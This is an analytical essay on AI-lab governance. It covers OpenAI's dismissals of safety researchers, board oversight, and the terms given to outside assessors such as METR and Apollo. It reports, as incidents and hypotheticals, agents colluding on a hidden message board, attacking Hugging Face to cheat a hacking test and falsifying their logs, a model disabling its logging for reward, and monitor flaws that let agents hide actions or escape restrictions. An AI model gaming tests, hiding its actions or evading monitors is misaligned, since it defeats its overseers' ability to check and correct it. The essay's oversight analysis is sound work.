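In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had been "struggling" for computing resources, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI creates committee to monitor safety of its artificial intelligence models* (2024). He also said publicly that he had disagreed with leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", Fortune reported. After Sutskever left, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into the research unit.

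Whether the shortage was interference or ordinary management depends on why executives allowed it, and Leike's statement does not establish the reason. But the company had made a promise, and a board could have checked whether the company kept it.

However, the promise was hard to check. It was based on the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so if the company's total later grew fivefold, the promised amount would be 4% of the new total. It also set no yearly amounts, so executives could have given the team very little by May 2024 and still maintained that they would deliver the rest by 2027.

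In the summer of 2024, Altman said that 20% of OpenAI's computing resources would go to safety, according to CapEdge. Because the promise covered all safety work, OpenAI could count everyday product safeguards towards it. A safety committee could make such a promise meaningful with a short quarterly table of what each safety team requested, what it received, and who refused the rest and why.

OpenAI had a policy that cancelled former employees' equity if they criticized the company. It dropped the policy the week before it announced its first safety committee. Anyone who had resigned over safety before then had a financial reason to keep quiet, so their silence is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

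### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on it. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the company, after an internal investigation, accused them of leaking, but that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to some of the directors, and the company gave him a warning. The alleged leak was a document about safety planning that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. He said the company told him it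 was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

If Aschenbrenner's account of that conversation is accurate, the memo contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI would struggle to show that it would have dismissed him without it. It is less clear whether the law protected the memo, because weak security is not always illegal and SB 53 was not yet in force. Izmailov's case gives OpenAI some support. He lost his job at the same time over an alleged leak and is not known to have sent the board a memo, so OpenAI may have been willing to dismiss people for leaking alone. The comparison is weak unless the two alleged leaks were similarly serious.

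thezvi suggests that this episode may have influenced OpenAI's later conduct, since giving Aschenbrenner a specific reason had made the company look worse. An employer that draws this lesson will say less next time, which protects it from criticism but makes its decisions harder for directors to review.

### The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the end of September 2026. Korbak and colleagues described their work in a letter afterwards. Korbak had investigated why monitorability had fallen in models like Astra, and he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni studied misaligned behaviour in models and also took part in that investigation. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and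 had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up.

None of them had hidden their views. thezvi quotes a post in which Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans at above 10%. He also quotes one in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Korbak's post is evidence that OpenAI tolerated some public criticism, at least until the autumn.

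The dispute grew out of Balesni and Korbak's work on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking a model's written reasoning. They had led a 2025 paper, with researchers from several laboratories, arguing that developers should preserve the ability to do this. In the summer of 2026, some AI company employees were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the research nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel.

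By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He told the Wall Street Journal, whose report Hindustan Times carried, that he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it with him.

METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access.

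On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI announced an internal investigation into the leak. Its security team called in several employees and asked three of them, Korbak, Balesni and Wang, to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the team suspected that Greenblatt was behind the leak and wanted to read what the three had written to him on Signal. The team found that some of the researchers had set messages in these chats to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

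Korbak says the company told him that he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels", and that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email.

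The three say in their letter that the executive had given Wang access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. Her inbox showed the executive's messages alongside her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. Her request to IT and her message to the executive should both have left records, so an investigator could check most of this in an afternoon.

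All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. They say the article in The Information damaged their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits, and Greenblatt denies giving the site confidential information. Korbak wrote on X that he believed he lost his job because he had spent months warning about the loss of monitorability (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

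They published their letter on 8 October. They addressed it to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council, and made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. It should preserve the monitorability of its models, and it should not pursue developments that reduce monitorability further while it relies on monitoring for safety.
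3. It should support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations, and set out clearly how employees may work with those organisations.

The letter's recommendations did not include giving them their jobs back or investigating their dismissals, so OpenAI could accept every one without explaining what it had done.

### OpenAI's reply

When the news broke on 1 October, OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and had broken "the trust essential to our work". In a longer response on 9 October, printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It did not describe that breach. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns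 and would remain very forgiving of mistakes made in good faith.

OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved Signal for this use, but that using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it did not object to Wang's access to the executive's email in itself, though it may still have objected to something she did with that access.

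The company's account could well be true. The design of its best model is among its most valuable secrets, and someone appeared to have leaked part of it. Its investigators then found disappearing messages between its staff and the person they suspected. Those messages might have cleared the researchers, but nobody could check them after they disappeared. An employer does not need to prove a leak to stop trusting someone with its secrets. Korbak correctly calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but a company investigating a leak has reason to dislike them.

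Secrecy can also serve safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's report "confused" but worried publicly about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. If a less monitorable design made models more powerful, leaking it could encourage competitors to copy it. The three researchers wanted to prevent the same race, so they are less likely to have leaked such a design on purpose.

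OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, but as thezvi points out, it would have said so whether or not it meant it, so its later conduct is better evidence. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that under OpenAI's terms, one of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having substantive talks with staff OpenAI has not approved in advance.

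### The five questions applied to the 2026 dismissals

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The leak investigation followed an article of 1 September | Korbak had warned about monitorability for months | When executives first discussed acting against each of them |
| Clarity of the rule | The policies were clear, and Signal was not an approved app | Policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written | What the policies said, and when staff received them |
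| Comparable staff | The company forgives mistakes made in good faith | Staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups could be next | What happened to the other employees in the investigation |
| Notice of the charge | Policy violations and a further breach of trust; no details in public | No written explanation of what they had mishandled | What the further breach was, and whether anyone asked them about it |
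| Investigator | A thorough internal investigation | Managers' reasons do not add up | Who set its scope, who made the final decision, and whether any director reviewed it |

METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, and The Information's article appeared six days later. An executive would have acted in the same weeks whether the motive was anger about the report or worry about the leak, so the timing doesn't support one explanation over the other.

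The dispute over the rules partly depends on which rules OpenAI means. Its general policy on confidential information may have been clear, but according to the letter, staff were developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation as they went along, and Balesni checked with his managers before sharing material. If his messages to those managers support this, it would be hard to fault him for sharing the same material later, but the messages would not excuse anything he had kept from his managers.

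How OpenAI treated other staff could be the most revealing evidence. At least one other employee faced questions in the leak investigation. If someone who had never criticised the company also used disappearing messages with Greenblatt and kept their job, OpenAI would have to explain the difference. In the company's favour, hundreds of its employees signed the petition on pacing, and nobody has reported that it dismissed them all. Pachocki expressed much the same worry about monitorability and is still chief scientist. OpenAI evidently does not dismiss everyone who holds these views, although it may treat a junior researcher who argues for them to outsiders more harshly than it treats a chief scientist.

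OpenAI's case is weakest on whether it gave the three employees notice of the allegations against them. According to the letter, there was a rumour inside the company that they had shared a board-level memo, but nobody ever asked them about it. The stated reasons for the dismissals also seem to have changed. Korbak says he was told in his dismissal meeting that the problem was his communication with METR, but the company did not link the dismissals to METR when it later gave its reasons to Fortune, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak's account of the meeting may be incomplete, and a written reason would have settled what the company's objection was.

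OpenAI has held its own directors to a higher standard. The WilmerHale review, as OpenAI summarised it, faulted the old board for dismissing Altman without a full inquiry or a chance to respond. His dismissal did receive an outside review afterwards, whereas the three researchers' cases were handled by the company's security team and addressed in a statement on X. A chief executive's dismissal deserves more attention than a researcher's, but the reasons for hearing the person's side before dismissing them are the same.

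On the public evidence, OpenAI handled the dismissals badly, but whether it retaliated is uncertain. The missing records could make its conduct look better or worse.

### Why management's investigation cannot settle the matter

As far as the public record shows, the SSC, Kolter and Christiano had not answered the letter or opened an inquiry by December 2026. They may have acted in private, but then the employees frightened by the dismissals, whom the committee most needs to hear from, have no way of knowing.

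The committee needed to do more than accept the conclusion in the security team's file, because a leak investigation examines what the researchers did, and a retaliation inquiry also has to examine what the executives did. The file might contain every surviving Signal message but nothing about why the team chose those phones, what other staff had done, or what executives wrote to one another about the three. Directors could read it, be convinced that someone broke a rule, and still not know whether the researchers' safety work contributed to the punishment.

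Executives also have an interest in the answer. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals on 29 October. They cite a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers do not identify these employees, and no public evidence shows that they were among the three dismissed. But if the account is right, executives knew of the warnings and would have a reason to prefer an inquiry that did not examine their response.

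The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, but individual members of Congress cannot compel a reply by letter, and no public reply was known by December.

The SSC is better placed to get answers. It could hire an outside lawyer who reports only to the committee and give that lawyer a short list of records to obtain:

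1. The request that opened the leak investigation, with its date and author.
2. The names of everyone whom the security team questioned, what it found about each, and what happened to them.
3. Executives' messages about the three researchers from July until the dismissals.
4. Every draft of the reasons for dismissing them.

The lawyer should then interview the three researchers and the people who decided to dismiss them. The Foundation has a right of access to the company's employees, so the company could not easily refuse a request that the Foundation's board supported.

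Some directors might have to stand aside. The board member who discussed the monitorability proposal with Balesni should not judge the case, because they are a witness to what he had permission to do. Christiano might also have to stand aside, because METR began as part of his Alignment Research Center. Executives could use that history to dismiss a finding they disliked, even though it does not make him biased. Recusals like these could reduce a committee of five to three, which is another reason to use an outside lawyer.

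### The argument from confidentiality

A company can have good reasons to say little about a dismissal. Employment records are private, and a public accusation could lead to a defamation claim. If OpenAI named the detail it believed someone had leaked, it would confirm that detail to competitors. It might also reveal how its security team traces leaks, which would help future leakers avoid detection. Even thezvi, who is sceptical of the company, accepts that it could have legal, ethical and practical reasons for its silence.

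A related objection is that if every dismissal on a safety team led to a board inquiry, managers might avoid dismissing even people who really had leaked secrets. Directors would spend their limited time on personnel files. An employee who expected dismissal for poor work could also raise a safety concern first and then claim protection.

These objections justify limits on an inquiry. The committee could limit itself to cases where a dismissed researcher had recently raised a serious concern and the company could not show that it had treated others the same way. This would exclude most ordinary dismissals.

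Confidentiality and privacy are much less convincing reasons to keep the facts from the committee. Its members already see confidential test results, and an outside lawyer has a professional duty to keep a client's secrets. The lawyer could read the disputed messages at OpenAI's offices without taking copies. Privacy is also a weaker argument when the researchers want an explanation. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them about any specific concerns, which it could have done privately.

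The public needs only the conclusion. The committee could state that an outside lawyer had reviewed the dismissals and comparable cases, and say whether the researchers' safety work contributed to their dismissal. This would reveal nothing about a model's design. But if the lawyer found retaliation, the statement would help the researchers sue, so the company's own lawyers would probably advise against publishing it. Before the inquiry begins, when nobody knows the outcome, the committee should therefore promise to publish the conclusion.

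## What outside assessors can establish for a board

An outside lawyer can tell a safety committee why executives dismissed a researcher, but not whether the researcher's findings were correct. To check the findings, directors need someone who can read training records and run tests, and who does not work for the executives. In 2026 some laboratories began to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory with access to its internal systems and staff.

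Part-time directors know most of a laboratory's research only from summaries. An assessor can check those summaries by confirming the company's own assessments or by testing its models with independent methods, a distinction made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In the earlier example of the model that switched off its logging, checking the company's work would have revealed the 118 cases that the briefing left out, and new tests might have shown that the model could get around the fix.

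### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The first big test of this kind of access followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research study how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice.

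They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Some also found a way to make the record show one command while they ran another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained such false entries, all of them small trials. A director who reads this learns that the agents' own records may be wrong, which a manager's summary of those records would probably not mention.

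The inquiry covered seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period the inquiry examined, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the later part of their break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

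The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack, all of which a safety committee would want to know about. The Decoder reports that METR had argued that a full inquiry should trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and ask whether the planned remedies would work, and that METR thought this could take weeks or months. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could learn from the narrower inquiry what the agents had done, but not whether a manager had ignored a warning about them.

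### How much METR could see

The investigators worked from data that OpenAI gave them and could not search its systems. They also could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing that model. The investigators spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, the company gave them 1,196 transcripts found by a simpler and broader search. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the message board's activity. A director without technical training could check a briefing against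 the original log in the same way.

The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. The investigators caught their own agents making mistakes and adopting the attackers' point of view too readily, and could not rule out that the agents had lied. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis free of charge. In a future inquiry, a committee could pay for an assessor to repeat part of the analysis with another developer's model, run on the laboratory's own computers so that no data leaves the laboratory.

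The investigators describe OpenAI as very forthcoming, although the company's staff had disagreed about how much METR should see. Both accounts could be true, since the company widened the investigators' access twice. But the SSC would not have learned of the disagreement from the inquiry's published findings.

### What METR could publish

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in a private version. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model.

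To help readers judge the gaps, the report opens with a redaction summary stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. METR included a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Readers still have to trust METR, but METR has seen the missing text and has less reason than the company to understate its importance.

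METR has some reason to be gentle with laboratories. Wijk and colleagues write that they depend on good relations with laboratories and knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say these concerns influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Any assessor who needs an invitation faces the same pressure. A board could reduce this pressure by promising access for several years, whatever the first report says.

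### The monitoring pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood took part in a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They were accompanied by OpenAI staff and worked on company devices that never left the building.

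The evaluators found several new flaws. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and another might have let OpenAI's coding agents escape their security restrictions and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs. A director could ask them to return for a day and try the same attacks again.

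OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in late October, more than two months after the pilot ended. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. The evaluators said they expected more openness in future.

These terms were stricter than those of the Hugging Face inquiry, which began a week later, and stricter than the practice OpenAI described in October. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the company said that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The terms evidently depend on what each group negotiates, so a safety committee should read the contract as well as the findings.

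### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators who could publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Reuters reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would reach competitors. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

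Anthropic announced its terms with METR ten days later. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*).

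METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. Anthropic has a strong incentive not to abuse its power to redact, because a public objection from its own assessor would be embarrassing.

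The excluded categories still matter. A new architecture can make a model harder to monitor, which worried the researchers OpenAI dismissed. METR could discover the effect by testing the finished model, but it might not be able to warn the board while engineers were still choosing the design. Legal material is also excluded. If Anthropic's lawyers investigated a researcher's dismissal, their file would probably be privileged, so METR could not read it, although a director of the company usually could.

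Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said banks get rotating teams of examiners, while METR's staff would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His objection is fair as to how much METR can cover, but a small team can still establish a specific fact, such as whether a briefing matches the test results behind it.

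Anthropic has three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the most access of any of them. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow studies and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing Anthropic's account of chemical and biological risks. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. A director who hears that "an outside evaluator" has reviewed a model should therefore ask which level the evaluator was on.

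### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The terms for Apollo Research, quoted by thezvi, are the most detailed. Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Apollo will study subversion, meaning that a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. It will assess four claims:

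1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during use inside the company.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

These claims are useful to a safety committee because each could turn out to be false. Apollo will publish one report on the incentives in training and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Both will describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess.

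OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the terms call an attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

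The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, because one employee's remark may be mistaken or unfair to a colleague. But it treats a researcher who describes pressure from a manager like one who misremembers a test result, and it relies on the manager's company to confirm the account. OpenAI also selects the staff Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The company can withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

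METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that this assignment was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

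Transluce, a research laboratory, will spend six weeks assessing whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover the right behaviour. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although serious harm can begin with those models, as Hugging Face discovered. A second assessment of about eight weeks may follow in early 2027, with information on how test results affect release decisions, the part that would interest the SSC most.

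The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models. OpenAI calls its own researchers the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings (ITPro), and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. A committee should not count Goodfire as an independent check on OpenAI's researchers, although its work may help them build safer models.

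### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Altman had promised the assessors access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. "They help you find your blind spots," she said of employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessor's team.

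The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed also consider the new terms a retreat from Altman's promise. In a statement that thezvi quotes, Mikita Balesni says that in the week he left, he saw outside assessors negotiating for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why the assessors had to negotiate when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

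OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It points out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step.

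Apollo's researchers have real access, and it is more generous than OpenAI's earlier practice. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that evaluators needed its approval to publish results from pre-release testing, and that it had the final say over what appeared in its own technical reports. But Apollo's researchers do not have what Altman promised, because they cannot freely read messages in a shared channel or ask anyone a question over lunch, as an employee usually can.

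### Who controls the assessors

The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with OpenAI's monitoring pilot and November agreements. "Not stated" means neither the companies' announcements nor press accounts settle the point.

| | Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | November agreements at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR's policy is to take no payment for independent assessments; Redwood's terms not stated | METR, under the same policy | METR, under the same policy; terms for the other three not stated |
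| Who can dismiss the assessor | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Access to staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo and Transluce can speak to staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Publication | Broad summary, with redactions the evaluators could not disclose | No veto; METR can dispute redactions | Apollo can explain the effect of redactions; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |
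| Direct report to a board committee | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

METR can afford to refuse payment because donors support it. According to METR, by August 2026 they had committed about $71 million in six months. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic also expects its evaluators to hold no shares in the developer and to receive no funding from it. A smaller organisation without such donors would find it much harder to work on these terms. According to Stan Ventures' summary of OpenAI's policy, OpenAI compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to the result. That removes the most direct incentive to report a favourable result, but an assessor could still want to please OpenAI in the hope of another contract.

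Selection and dismissal are harder problems than pay. Executives who choose an assessor may prefer one who asks easier questions, and because they control the building and the computers, they could presumably end the assessor's access too. American law addresses this in accounting by making a listed company's audit committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing its financial auditor. A safety committee could take over the same decisions about safety assessors without a law requiring it.

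Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but assessors would have less to compare because it would be harder for one team to study four companies, as METR did in early 2026. A director who learns that a model evades its monitors in 3% of tests would want to know whether competitors' models do so in 1% or 10%.

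### An unfavourable finding under the redaction rule

Suppose an Apollo researcher discovers why the model in the earlier example switched off its logging. In the training records, the model did this in 400 episodes and received more reward than usual in 300 of them. The scoring program rewarded speed, and logging slowed the model down. An engineer on the approved list then tells her that his manager knew about this in the spring and postponed the fix to avoid delaying the launch.

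Apollo writes that training gave the model an incentive to hide its actions, which contradicts the first of the four claims. OpenAI asks Apollo to remove the description of the scoring program and the two figures, because competitors could learn from them how it trains its models. The rule allows this, but it does not allow OpenAI to remove the conclusion just because it looks bad. The public would therefore still read the conclusion and that OpenAI had removed the evidence for it. Apollo could add that the missing evidence was strong, but readers could not check how common the problem was.

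The engineer's remark would be much less likely to appear. Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof, such as a dated message from the manager. Without access to Slack, it might never find such proof. If OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. Readers might then learn that an employee had said something OpenAI would not confirm, but not that it concerned a postponed repair.

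OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could learn everything an assessor finds, since its members can already see confidential test results. But OpenAI has not announced that assessors will send the committee their unredacted drafts. If a draft goes only to executives, they could tell the committee just that an assessor found a scoring problem and the company fixed it. The directors would then know less than a member of the public who had read Apollo's report. They could ask for the draft or talk to Apollo privately, if they thought to. It would be safer to require assessors to send the committee every draft on the day it reaches the company, with a list of the redactions OpenAI requests and the attestations it refuses to give.

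Under Anthropic's agreement, METR could probably publish more. It could report on the postponed repair as a safety practice and publicly dispute a redaction of the figures. Public accounts of the agreement mention no attestation rule. However, if the cause lay in the model's architecture rather than its scoring program, METR might never see it. Under the terms of OpenAI's summer pilot, the public might have learned only that evaluators had found some flaws.

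### The White House accord and Illinois's audits

OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitment to outside assessment of its safeguards, the third layer of the White House accord. That description fits Apollo's fourth claim, on detection, and METR's planned monitoring assessment. But thezvi points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A company could have a monitor that works well in every test and still leave it off during an expensive training run.

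Under the accord, a board committee would receive assessment reports, which the November terms do not provide for, but it is unclear whether the committee should receive the full report or the public version. The accord is also voluntary, so a company could stop the assessments after an embarrassing one.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. A legal duty makes it harder for executives to cancel an audit when they expect a bad result, but it does not by itself make the auditor independent. An auditor whom the executives choose each year still has a reason to keep them happy, so a safety committee should choose the auditor even where the law leaves the choice to the company.

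### What an audit can miss about pressure on staff

An auditor can check a test that was run, but pressure often affects researchers earlier, as when one decides not to propose a test because the last one annoyed her manager. No document records her decision, so the auditor still finds a complete file for every test on the list.

Softened wording is nearly as hard to detect. A phrase like "occasional logging failures in long tasks" looks like a careful scientist's description, and an auditor who sees only the final version has no reason to suspect that an earlier one was more alarming. Even with both versions, the auditor might not know whether the manager changed the text to correct an exaggeration or to protect a launch date.

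Interviews can fill some of these gaps only if staff feel free to talk. Since the dismissals at OpenAI, an employee on the approved list may hesitate to tell Apollo about a difficult manager, and one not on the list would know that Apollo had to involve OpenAI before having a serious conversation with them. An assessor could then report that no interviewee had described pressure, and executives could cite this as good news.

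A committee can ask assessors to look for signs of pressure. They could pick ten briefings at random and compare every draft, noting who made each change and whether that person gave a technical reason. They could list the safety tests that managers cancelled or refused computing power, and check whether these were more often tests that threatened a launch. They could also choose their own interviewees. If the assessors found that managers had cancelled 12 of 40 tests in the month before a launch but only 3 of 40 in an ordinary month, the committee would know which managers to question, though it could not be sure of their motives.
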